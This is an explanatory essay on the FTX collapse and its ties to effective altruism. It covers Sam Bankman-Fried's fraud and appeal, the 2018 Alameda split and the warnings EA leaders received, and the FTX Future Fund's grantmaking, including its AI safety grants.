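# The FTX collapse and effective altruism: donor dependence, personal trust and the lessons for AI safety

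## What FTX was and how it was tied to effective altruism

FTX was an exchange for cryptocurrencies, which are digital coins such as bitcoin. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019, and at its height it was the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. On 11 November 2022 it filed for bankruptcy with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had also been one of the largest donors to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of his donations went to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. No one has alleged that leaders of EA took part in the fraud or knew of it. People still dispute why warnings about Bankman-Fried's character, some made four years before FTX failed, had so little effect.

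### Effective altruism, earning to give and AI safety

EA took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford. One of them, Will MacAskill, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which builds the movement's community. EA starts from the idea that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, so donors should compare them before giving. Two other EA ideas are relevant to FTX. "Earning to give" is the advice to take a highly paid job and donate much of the pay. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

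Longtermists have reason to worry most about whatever could end or permanently damage civilisation, and many in EA came to see advanced AI as the greatest such threat, or close to it. In the 2010s few universities or foundations funded work on AI safety. Much of the field's early money came from EA donors, above all the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Much of its early staff also came from EA, whose career advisers steered graduates towards the field. FTX looked like a second large source of money for the same work.

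TIME's 2023 investigation *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* traces his ties to EA back to 2013, when MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried went to work at Jane Street, a firm that trades with mathematical models. In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm.

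Alameda was, fairly literally, an EA project. Its founders planned to give half the profits to EA causes, and Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that almost all the early staff had joined for EA reasons. The first capital came from two EA donors. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm about $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether, a figure TIME takes from the news site Semafor. People close to the firm told TIME that without such donors, raising a similar sum would have taken months and the terms would have been worse.

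Mac Aulay, the rest of the management team and about half the staff left Alameda in 2018 after failing to remove Bankman-Fried. He rebuilt it with a few allies and opened FTX in the spring of 2019. He sat on CEA's board until 2019. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund, a grant programme aimed at the long-term future, gave away more than $160 million in under nine months.

### Why an exchange must keep deposits apart

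An exchange brings buyers and sellers together and takes a small fee on each trade. A crypto exchange usually also holds its customers' dollars and coins for them between trades. A trading firm such as Alameda buys and sells with its own or borrowed money, profiting when it judges prices well and losing when it does not. Trading this way is risky, while collecting fees is fairly safe, so the exchange must not let the trading firm use its customers' deposits.

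Suppose customers hold $100 million on an exchange, and the exchange quietly lends $60 million of it to a trading firm under the same owner. Nothing looks wrong while customers withdraw a few million a day. But if they ask for more than $40 million at once, the exchange cannot pay. Even if the trading firm still owns assets worth $60 million, it may need months to sell them. The exchange is then illiquid. If the assets have fallen to $20 million, it is also insolvent, and customers bear the losses from trades they never agreed to. Such a loan is easier to make and harder to detect when a company commingles funds, meaning it pools customers' money with its own so that nobody can easily tell whose money is whose.

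FTX's terms of service ruled out this use of deposits, as MacAskill noted in the week of the collapse, and Bankman-Fried had claimed in a tweet, which he later deleted, that FTX never invested them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that there was no meaningful separation between FTX customers' funds and Alameda's. This was possible partly because, in FTX's early days, customers wired dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, also testified that FTX's software let Alameda's balance fall far below zero, when it would have closed out any other customer. Bankman-Fried stood to gain from such lending and controlled the only people who could have refused it.

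### The collapse

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details from a leaked Alameda balance sheet. A large part of the firm's assets was FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued. The value of FTT depended mainly on trust in FTX, so any doubt about the exchange would reduce the value of the assets that Alameda needed to pay its debts. On 6 November the head of Binance, a larger rival, said that his company would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days. FTX stopped paying out on 8 November. Binance signed a provisional agreement to buy the exchange but dropped it a day later. On 11 November FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned. John Ray, the specialist who took over the company, told Congress that he had never seen such a failure of corporate controls.

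A Manhattan jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts, two of fraud and five of conspiracy. Three of his closest deputies, including Wang and Alameda's chief executive Caroline Ellison, had pleaded guilty. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, they testified that he had directed them to use customer deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. He admitted mistakes in running FTX but told the court he had never stolen funds.

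In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, the total losses Kaplan counted: about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026) reports that Kaplan also found Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand.

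### The appeal, the pardon request and the repayments

Bankman-Fried has argued ever since that FTX and Alameda were illiquid but not insolvent. He says that they always held enough to repay everyone eventually, and that Kaplan wrongly kept him from showing this to the jury. On 12 June 2026 three judges of the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit (2026), unanimously rejected the argument. They relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which a person can commit fraud by obtaining money through a material lie, even without intending the victim to lose money. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, the judges found that the fraud on customers was complete once Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, however firmly he believed that he could return it. The judges also upheld the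 $11 billion forfeiture, although at the hearing in November 2025 they had questioned whether it was unconstitutionally large.

If the crime was the transfer itself, anyone who knew of the transfers knew of the crime, even in a month when Alameda was making money. Someone who had seen only healthy accounts could not tell from them whether FTX was keeping its promise.

In September 2026 Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. He contends that prosecutors told the jury of huge customer losses while the trial judge barred him from responding, and that the forfeiture violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reported that the court should decide by the end of the year whether to hear the case. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon, though Trump had told the New York Times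 in January 2026 that he did not plan to grant one, according to UPI (2026). In December 2026 Trump granted clemency to 63 more people. The Daily Beast's *Trump Issues Sweeping Pardons to 63 Criminals* names only a handful of them, and Bankman-Fried is not among those named. He is currently due for release in 2044.

Customers have had most of their dollars back, and in many cases more. The bankruptcy court approved a repayment plan in October 2024, and FTX (2026) announced a fifth payout, of about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. By October, according to iProUP's *Netflix estrena una serie sobre FTX*, the estate had distributed around $10 billion. Ordinary customer claims had been paid at 105% of their approved value and small "convenience" claims at 120%, with some claims still under review. Part of the money came from selling FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic.

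These percentages make the outcome look better than it was. Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026) explains that the plan fixed each claim at the dollar value of the customer's holdings in November 2022, when crypto prices were low. A customer with one bitcoin on FTX had a claim of about $17,000, but one bitcoin cost more than $60,000 when the court approved the plan. Although the estate has repaid customers in full in dollars, many of them are much poorer than if FTX had kept their coins.

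### What a person might have known

Much of the argument about EA's part in this turns on the word "knew", and people use it for at least three different things.

- That Bankman-Fried was a bad manager: careless with records and impatient with controls.
- That he was dishonest: willing to mislead colleagues, investors or lenders.
- That he was stealing deposits: moving FTX customers' money to Alameda.

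Someone who knows that a founder keeps poor books should want audited accounts before relying on him. Someone who knows that he lies should keep him off boards, decline to vouch for him, and probably think hard before building a programme on his money. Someone who knows that he is stealing customers' deposits should go to the authorities. Evidence that a leader in effective altruism knew about the poor books, or even the lies, does not show that the leader knew about the theft.

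According to TIME, colleagues from Alameda told MacAskill and other EA leaders in 2018 and 2019 that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and refused to follow ordinary business practices. None of them says they warned of specific crimes or foresaw a fraud on this scale. Those who warned in 2018 could hardly have done so, since prosecutors date the fraud from 2019 and FTX had no customers before then. MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while an independent investigation was under way. In *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), written in the week of the collapse, MacAskill said that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if the reports were true, Bankman-Fried had betrayed that trust.

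One comment under that statement shows that someone could suspect a problem at FTX without knowing about the fraud. In August 2022, the commenter had asked a friend, a small-scale crypto trader with no link to EA, what he thought of Bankman-Fried. The friend described a predatory trading firm that was barely separate from the exchange. He had spotted the conflict of interest at the centre of the fraud three months before the collapse, but he still kept most of his savings on FTX and lost them.

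Still, the levels are connected, because someone who lies to business partners and dislikes accounting is a worse custodian of other people's money and more likely to misuse it. Informed people disagree about how much higher the risk was, and whether a reasonable person would have seen it before November 2022.

### Three claims to test

Critics of EA, many of them inside the movement, have offered three explanations for why the warnings had so little effect. All three could be true, but they call for different fixes. Finding more donors, for example, would not stop friends from vetting friends.

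One explanation is reliance on a single large donor. An organisation or field is funder-dependent if losing one donor would force it to stop working or change course. This explanation would be stronger if groups had no other way to pay their staff in 2022, or if people's caution about Bankman-Fried faded as his fortune grew. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance had he not been so rich. But the timing counts against this explanation. The first complaints reached EA leaders in 2018, when he ran a trading firm that had just lost half its staff, four years before the Future Fund. If leaders set the complaints aside then, his grants cannot be the reason, though the hope of future grants might be.

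Personal ties may also have mattered, because people who had known Bankman-Fried for years may have skipped checks that they would have made on a stranger. Donor due diligence means finding out who a donor is and where the money comes from before accepting a gift. The claim would be stronger if records showed that nobody asked, or that a friend's assurance settled the matter, and weaker if strangers who did ask were fooled just as badly. Commenters under MacAskill's statement disagreed about this. One pointed out that professional investors and traders had missed the fraud although they could have made billions by spotting it, and thought it unfair to expect a charity's advisers to do better. Another replied that MacAskill and the Future Fund's leaders had more direct information about Bankman-Fried's personality and the people around him. Both points seem right. Investors were better placed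 to see the accounts, while EA's leaders were better placed to judge his character, so the investors' failure is a much better excuse for EA's leaders missing the theft than for their ignoring the reports of dishonesty.

The last explanation is reluctance to scrutinise insiders. It goes with insularity, where money, jobs, friendships and information circulate within one group, so outsiders seldom check its judgements. Complaints that stayed private, inquiries carried out by friends of the accused, and witnesses who kept quiet to protect their careers would support this explanation. One such witness, an early Alameda employee, told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA discouraged people from speaking against him. The explanation would be weaker if someone independent had looked into the complaints and reached a fair conclusion on what was then known, or if the complaints were so entangled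 in a business quarrel that an outsider would have doubted them too.

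## The 2018 split at Alameda and how the warnings were received

The dispute behind those complaints began within months of Alameda's founding, when the firm had about 30 employees. Both sides, their financial backers and the people who later had to judge between them all belonged to the effective altruism movement.

### Missing records and disputed shares

Alameda's steadier profits came from arbitrage, buying a coin on one exchange and selling it for more on another, which doesn't require predicting whether the coin will rise. A firm doing this has to keep track of its coins and cash, because a coin stuck between two exchanges can fall in price before the firm sells it.

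Former Alameda staff told the Wall Street Journal in 2022 that they had proposed proper systems for risk, compliance and accounting (the report also ran on Fox Business as *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*). Bankman-Fried rejected these because he thought they would slow trading and cut profits, although he had come from Jane Street, which has extensive controls. He also bet heavily on the price of ether against the advice of some colleagues. Poor records contributed to delays in a series of transfers of XRP, a coin associated with the company Ripple, and the delays cost Alameda several million dollars. Alexander Pack, an outside investor who ran checks on the firm, told Fortune in 2022 that a series of trading errors had cost about $15 million. In one of them, staff forgot to close a position in a coin that then lost some 90% of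 its value.

Bouscal, the former engineer, told TIME that Bankman-Fried kept Alameda's operating and trading money in one pool. In the comments on MacAskill's EA Forum post *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), one reader called this a badge of fraud. Another answered that a firm trading its own capital normally has no reason to separate the two, so a single pool points to incompetence. That reply seems right for 2018, when only the firm's wealthy backers were at risk. The practice became far more dangerous once Bankman-Fried was also holding customers' deposits.

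Ownership was also in dispute. According to a document that TIME reviewed, early executives believed they had an agreement that would leave Bankman-Fried with 40% control. Two people told TIME he had instead registered himself as sole owner. Through a lawyer, he declined to answer the magazine's questions. A commenter under MacAskill's post alleged a smaller broken promise, saying that Bankman-Fried had agreed with Mac Aulay not to run a trading algorithm unattended and then did so anyway. If these accounts are accurate, they bear more on whether he kept his promises than on his competence. An inquiry could also have checked the ownership claim against the paperwork.

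Michael Lewis's 2023 book *Going Infinite* recounts that early Alameda lost track of millions of dollars. As retold in the review *Michael Lewis's Going Infinite*, $4 million in Ripple's coin went missing, Bankman-Fried could not explain the loss and was not very concerned, and the management team left. The coins later turned up, stuck in other exchanges.

Accounts differ on how much this one loss mattered. One commenter under MacAskill's post thought the whole split was about whether to tell investors of the missing $4 million. A member of the group that resigned replied that this had not been the main motive. This member had checked the agenda for the buyout meeting and had not found the missing transfer on it, but said that "benign management dispute" did not seem a fair description either. DL News, citing Lewis's book, reports that Mac Aulay attributed her departure to "100 small things".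 The missing coins were therefore probably one grievance among many. Their return suggests that nobody had stolen them, but it also supports the complaint about records, since the firm had been unable to locate $4 million.

### The confrontation of April 2018

In early April four executives called Bankman-Fried to a conference room in the firm's new offices in Berkeley, California. They had prepared a planning document, which TIME later reviewed. In it they accused him of gross negligence, of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor performance. They wrote that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone and that he would lie "for his own gain".

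They offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would quit if he refused. According to documents he wrote in 2018, which the Journal saw, the offer was $1 million. Two people present told TIME that he sat in silence and then walked out. He refused the next day. The other four members of the management team resigned, along with roughly half the staff. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the United States because her work visa depended on Alameda.

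Fox Business reported that about a dozen people stayed, most of them less experienced. The firm's assets, which had passed $100 million early in the year, fell to about $30 million that spring as some investors withdrew their money.

Bankman-Fried told the Journal in 2022 that the others had left because of personal disputes and their lack of productivity, and that Alameda had dealt with the problems they raised. In his 2018 documents he was more apologetic, admitting that nobody had been making sure the trading and accounting were sound and that he had been curt and unempathetic. He wrote that the firm had addressed the accounting problems in March, which would be before the confrontation, and that it had become happier and more productive after the others left.

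In the passages the Journal quoted, Bankman-Fried admits to sloppiness and to being a poor boss, but not to misleading anyone. A reader with only this self-criticism to go on could easily conclude that the complaints were true, that they were all about management, and that he had learned from them. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill recalled that Bankman-Fried had written tens of thousands of words analysing the split and admitting mistakes. Knowing more now, MacAskill sees "notable omissions" in that writing.

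### Two accounts of what the leaders heard

Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three leading figures in EA in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The three were MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the FTX Future Fund. At least three people cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, and Karnofsky did not respond. MacAskill gave his own account in April 2024.

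| | TIME's sources | MacAskill, in *Personal reflections on FTX*, and Clearer Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| What the complaints were about | Dishonesty, taking full ownership after promising otherwise, and unethical conduct, as well as missing controls | Recklessness, lack of interest in management, bad handling of conflict, and wanting to double down rather than accept a lower return |
| Relationships with subordinates | Mac Aulay raised them as inappropriate | He did not hear this in connection with the split. He knew of one colleague whom Bankman-Fried had dated and heard nothing bad about it |
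| How MacAskill responded | He took Bankman-Fried's side and treated the matter as one person's word against another's | He took no side, had no view on who was more in the right, and was more in touch with those who had left |
| What he concluded | That the concerns were "rumor", according to an email by another EA leader | That Alameda was a folly and was going to fail |

The accounts agree on more than the table suggests. In both, several people who had worked with Bankman-Fried complained to MacAskill about him, and MacAskill did not settle who was right. They differ mainly on whether anyone told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

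On that point the evidence leans towards TIME's account. The email about "rumor" came from another senior figure in EA, who wrote that they had raised Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill. TIME places the exchange around the end of 2018, whereas MacAskill was writing from memory six years later. It would also be odd if people who had just accused Bankman-Fried, in a planning document, of lying had complained to MacAskill only about his management. MacAskill's written list omits dishonesty but doesn't rule out that someone mentioned it, and one commenter asked him to explain the difference between his account and the magazine's.

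MacAskill's account has some support. He showed his paragraphs to several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment in 2018, and they said it was accurate. They could confirm their own views and what they had told him, but not what Mac Aulay had said. TIME does not report that any of the three leaders saw the planning document, which was much harsher than the complaints MacAskill remembers. The people who left also had different reasons. One of MacAskill's commenters observed that people seldom leave over one thing, so a listener could have heard mostly about bad management from one former employee and mostly about broken promises from another.

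MacAskill most likely heard about dishonesty in some form and took it as part of a messy business quarrel. People reportedly warned Beckstead and Karnofsky too, but there is no account from either of them.

### The alleged threat

Bouscal made a more serious allegation to TIME. She said that in late 2018 she was waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport while Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill by phone. Bouscal talked to her immediately afterwards and got the impression that MacAskill was hostile, believed Bankman-Fried's version and had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. Bouscal and Mac Aulay had once dated and were still close friends.

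MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he was distressed to read this and had no memory of threatening anyone. He contacted the person concerned. He said that their conversation had been heated and tense, but that the person did not think he had been trying to intimidate them. As he remembered it, they had been arguing about something other than the split at Alameda.

Bouscal was reporting her impression of a call that someone else had made, and MacAskill what the other party had since told him, so both versions are second-hand on the main point. A public account from Mac Aulay herself would settle more than either. The two versions could both be right about the tone of the call, since someone can feel threatened by a powerful person who does not mean to threaten, but they conflict about its subject. One commenter under MacAskill's post could easily believe in a heated argument without threats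 but found it hard to believe that the call had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried. Another doubted the allegation because they believed some of those who left Alameda had a record of being untrustworthy, but gave no example and admitted to not having looked into it fully.

### How Bankman-Fried left the CEA board

The complaints also reached CEA itself, because Bankman-Fried sat on the board of its American arm. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) cites a person with knowledge of the discussions, who said that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. CEA declined to comment. Neither MacAskill nor Bankman-Fried, who was an investor in Semafor, responded. By the end of 2018, according to TIME, senior figures were debating his place on the board by email. He left in 2019.

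MacAskill described the same months in *Personal reflections on FTX*. After the split, he asked an unnamed Alameda investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee with no link to Alameda then suggested that Bankman-Fried step down because he did not add to the board's diversity, he brought no unique skills or experience, and CEA now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. Bankman-Fried also became busier over the next year. In mid-2019, CEA began to reform the board, and he agreed to leave.

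The investor was a poor person to ask, however honest. MacAskill regarded them as the most reliable source on the dispute and as largely on the side of those who had left, but they still had money in Alameda. A lender also needs to know different things about a person than a charity does. If a borrower is untrustworthy but good at trading, a lender can cut the loan, charge more interest and carry on. A charity's trustees mostly need to be able to rely on one another's word, and a profitable trading record is little evidence that they can.

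None of the reasons MacAskill gives for Bankman-Fried's departure from the board concern honesty. Anyone who looked into Bankman-Fried later would have learned that a busy founder had stepped down while the board was changing its membership. If the trustees had reached even a cautious finding about his conduct, people could have consulted it when he returned as a donor in 2021.

A person CEA contacted told TIME that the organization ran an internal investigation in 2019 relating to CEA and Alameda, and that MacAskill conducted part of it. CEA did not answer TIME's requests to discuss Bankman-Fried's departure. If the report is right, one of the investigators had known Bankman-Fried for years and had already heard the complaints about him in private. CEA would have struggled to find anyone neutral on its staff, since its former chief executive was the main accuser and some of its employees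 had quit Alameda.

It was also unclear whose job it was to handle the warnings. One commenter under MacAskill's post had taken concerns to CEA's community health team and found it under-resourced. Another replied that the team normally dealt with problems between individuals and was not equipped to judge whether someone was running a business responsibly. That is a fair defence of the team, but not of the trustees. As a third commenter argued, any charity has to consider whether its leaders and major donors are fit for the role, and Bankman-Fried was on the board when the complaints arrived.

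### Who was believed, and what it cost to speak

The simplest version of the personal-trust claim is that EA's leaders believed a friend over strangers. That does not fit 2018, because the accusers were insiders as well. Mac Aulay had run CEA, and Bouscal told TIME that every other long-time member of EA at Alameda had left over the same concerns. MacAskill, for his part, says that he was not in touch with Bankman-Fried in 2020, and that even in 2022 the two of them never simply spent time together as friends. (TIME calls them old friends, and in a 2022 dinner invitation MacAskill called him "my friend".)

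Personal history still affected whom leaders believed. A senior member of the community, who heard about the warnings only afterwards, told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at CEA. They therefore partly discounted the person with the closest view of Bankman-Fried's conduct over an earlier, unrelated conflict. A stranger with the same evidence would not have had that history with them, but might not have been heard at all. After the split, Mac Aulay withdrew from the movement, while Bankman-Fried stayed on CEA's board for another year.

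MacAskill has accepted part of the criticism. In *Personal reflections on FTX* he wrote that he had been too quick to assume that people who presented themselves as part of the EA team were trustworthy and honest. He told Clearer Thinking that within six months of their first meeting, Bankman-Fried had taken an internship at Jane Street in order to earn to give, when most people who heard the idea only nodded along. This was good evidence that Bankman-Fried was committed to giving, but much weaker evidence about how he would treat business partners.

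People who had never been Bankman-Fried's friends dealt with him differently. Pack, the outside investor, kept asking questions, and Fortune reports that after some months Alameda's executives told him about the trading losses that had led several of their colleagues to leave. Like Pack, the investors who withdrew in the spring of 2018 did not need to decide whether Bankman-Fried was a liar, because they could reduce their exposure while the matter was unclear. CEA could have done something similar by asking Bankman-Fried to step back from the board until someone had investigated the complaints.

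One employee stayed silent because of Bankman-Fried's standing in EA. Another person, who did warn others, told TIME that he had threatened to destroy them and had said that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him over them. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that since the collapse he had heard of a case in which Bankman-Fried threatened to damage someone's reputation, but that he had seen nothing of the kind himself. Another former employee, in a comment MacAskill reproduced, recalled telling people "pretty freely" that Bankman-Fried played hardball and was miserable to work under. Perhaps people risked less by calling him a hard boss than by calling him a liar, particularly if they hoped to work at organisations whose leaders thought well of him.

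None of the former staff took their concerns to a regulator, according to Fox Business. At the time, Alameda was small and invested only for wealthy individuals, so no ordinary savers were at risk.

### What Alameda's success did and did not prove

Many of those who left had expected Alameda to fail, but by 2021 it and FTX appeared to be worth billions, and investors such as Sequoia and BlackRock had backed the exchange. This suggested to MacAskill that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured, according to his *Personal reflections on FTX*. He also had reason to believe that the critics had changed their minds. During 2022, he says, former Alameda staff, investors or advisers with old grievances did things like advise the Future Fund, accept a grant from it or trade on FTX, and some kept a large share of their wealth on the exchange. As far as he remembers, none of those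 he was in touch with that year raised concerns. One of the core people who had left, probably the one with the most animosity towards Bankman-Fried, wrote to him after the collapse that they had been as surprised as anyone.

The former employee who had called Bankman-Fried miserable to work under explained in a comment why they had changed their mind. They had thought that Alameda would blow up and that FTX was a bad idea. They wrote that they "had just conceded epistemic defeat on this issue" because both predictions seemed to have failed completely, and saying anything more negative would have felt like refusing to learn from events.

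The critics had predicted that Alameda would collapse, and it made a fortune instead. They had probably misjudged something, so it was reasonable to trust their other judgements a bit less. But their 2018 complaints also included things they said they had seen, such as misreported numbers and a broken agreement about shares. Whether those reports were true did not depend on what Alameda earned afterwards.

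Suppose that in 2018 someone put the chance that Bankman-Fried was habitually dishonest at one in three. His becoming a billionaire should lower that estimate only if honest founders were more likely than dishonest ones to become billionaires. Crypto in 2021 was a booming, lightly regulated market. There was little reason to think it favoured honest founders, and dishonesty might even have helped.

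The critics' own behaviour is better evidence, but only about whether they suspected theft. One commenter dismissed it entirely, arguing that staying close to FTX and the Future Fund meant staying close to money. That may explain why someone would accept a grant or give advice, but not why someone would leave most of his life savings on the exchange, as MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that one person had done. That person must have believed the deposits were safe. So the former critics almost certainly did not suspect theft, which matters most for anyone accused of ignoring a fraud. This does not show that they had come to think Bankman-Fried honest, since people often use a bank without admiring its chief executive.

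The evidence was also less independent than it seemed. MacAskill took both the companies' success and the critics' change of mind as signs that the old complaints were out of date. But judging by the one critic who explained the change, the critics had changed their minds because the companies succeeded. Nobody in these accounts describes learning anything new about how Bankman-Fried kept records or treated investors.

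MacAskill now thinks that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but that knowing how FTX was governed would have helped far more, because it had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Bankman-Fried's colleagues at Alameda had made much the same complaint about that company in 2018, when they asked for proper controls and he refused. In 2021, anyone who remembered that complaint but thought he might have changed could have asked who at FTX had the power to overrule him.

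## The FTX Future Fund and the projects that relied on it

By 2022, many people who had never traded on FTX had a stake in who could overrule Bankman-Fried. His foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in late February, and by the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments. Some recipients could have managed without the money, but others had hired staff or changed careers because of it.

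### How the fund chose its grants

Beckstead, who ran the fund, had previously made grants at Open Philanthropy. MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked with him, and Avital Balwit joined a few months later. According to the fund's launch post, they planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. They most wanted to fund projects that might one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, in areas such as AI safety, pandemic prevention, economic growth and EA itself.

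The same post named four donors. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also made major contributions. But all four owed their fortunes to FTX and Alameda, so in practice the fund had a single source of money.

The Future Fund gave out money in three ways. It held a three-week open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications. Its staff also found some projects themselves and made most of the largest grants directly. Finally, through regranting, the fund gave outsiders budgets and let them propose recipients, because it expected well-connected people to know of good projects its staff had never heard of. According to the fund's announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the first group had 21 regrantors. By April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each.

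Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, published the results so far. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Route | Grants and investments | Money | AI portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
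| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 grants, $20 million |

The fund's staff usually answered regrantors' proposals within 72 hours, screening them mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the grant within a day, so the student could accept it before an offer from a law firm expired.

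Beckstead and colleagues treated the year as an experiment in giving money away at scale. They liked regranting best, because it took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call and led them to projects they would otherwise have missed. They paid regrantors partly according to the amount and quality of their grants, but more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The open call disappointed the staff because few founders from outside their usual circles came forward. One reader of the update asked whether three weeks was long enough for someone with a full-time job and no ties to EA to write a proposal.

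### How much went to AI safety

The fund reported that AI received $20 million of the first $132 million, about 15%. The EA community received more ($34 million), as did work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million).

Readers can check this figure against the published lists of grants, which also name the recipients. A copy dated 27 July 2022, *ftx grants*, has 112 entries totalling about $91 million, which is fewer than half of the grants but most of the money. Going by their descriptions, 34 entries are at least partly about AI safety, and these total about $13.7 million. (Two of them, worth $1.3 million together, also covered immigration policy or pandemics.) The $13.7 million is also 15% of the money listed, so the fund's own figure seems sound.

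The AI grants varied widely in size. Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of language models, received $5 million, more than a third of the AI money on the list. This was a regrant, made on one outside recommendation, and it accounted for a quarter of everything the fund had spent on AI by June. About $4 million more went to seven university researchers and their groups. The mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell received $1.5 million for alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. At Berkeley, Anca Dragan received $800,000 to help AI systems learn human values, and Sergey Levine received $600,000 to study whether language models might learn to deceive people. A summer course in machine learning safety for up to 100 students received $490,000. Many of the other grants were for $28,000 to $50,000 and paid one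 person to do research for a few months.

The fund kept making grants after June. It eventually gave away at least $160 million, and TIME traces over $33 million of that to organisations connected with MacAskill. CEA received $13.9 million. Longview Philanthropy, where he was on the advisory board, received $17.9 million, and the Global Priorities Institute, whose advisory board he chaired, received $1.2 million. All three are charities or research bodies, and none of this money was a payment to MacAskill. But he was on the fund's team while it made these grants, so he had a role at both the funder and the recipients.

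According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, the New York Times later counted about $30 million for AI safety. Its total was more than $530 million, given or promised to over 70 organisations working on AI, but $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, not a grant.

Other funders' totals give a rough sense of how important $20 million or $30 million was to the field in 2022, though they cover different periods and causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is the early Alameda lender Jaan Tallinn, gave away roughly $18 million that year (Skoglund and Jona 2023, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*). The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker inside Effective Ventures (EV), recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues 2023, *April 2023*). Open Philanthropy made more than $650 million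 in grants across all its causes, far more than either (Berger, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*).

| Funder | Period | Money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund | late February to June 2022 | $20 million | AI only |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | about $18 million | All its long-term causes, including AI |
| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2022 to April 2023 | $13.0 million | All its long-term causes, including AI |
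| Open Philanthropy | 2022 | over $650 million | All causes, from global health to AI |

In about four months, the FTX fund gave more to AI than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes in a year. It was probably the field's second-largest donor in 2022, though far from the only one. The sums were small by today's standards. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone for 2025.

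### What happened when the money stopped

The Future Fund's five team members, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned together in the week of the collapse. In a joint statement, they said they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Hundreds of people needed to know whether they would be paid, and the staff who had approved their grants had left, though they offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

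Recipients who had not yet been paid would not get their grants. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, drawing on reporting by Reuters, describes others who had received their grants but feared having to repay them or doubted that it was right to keep them. At least 20 of the fund's recipients were researchers at leading universities.

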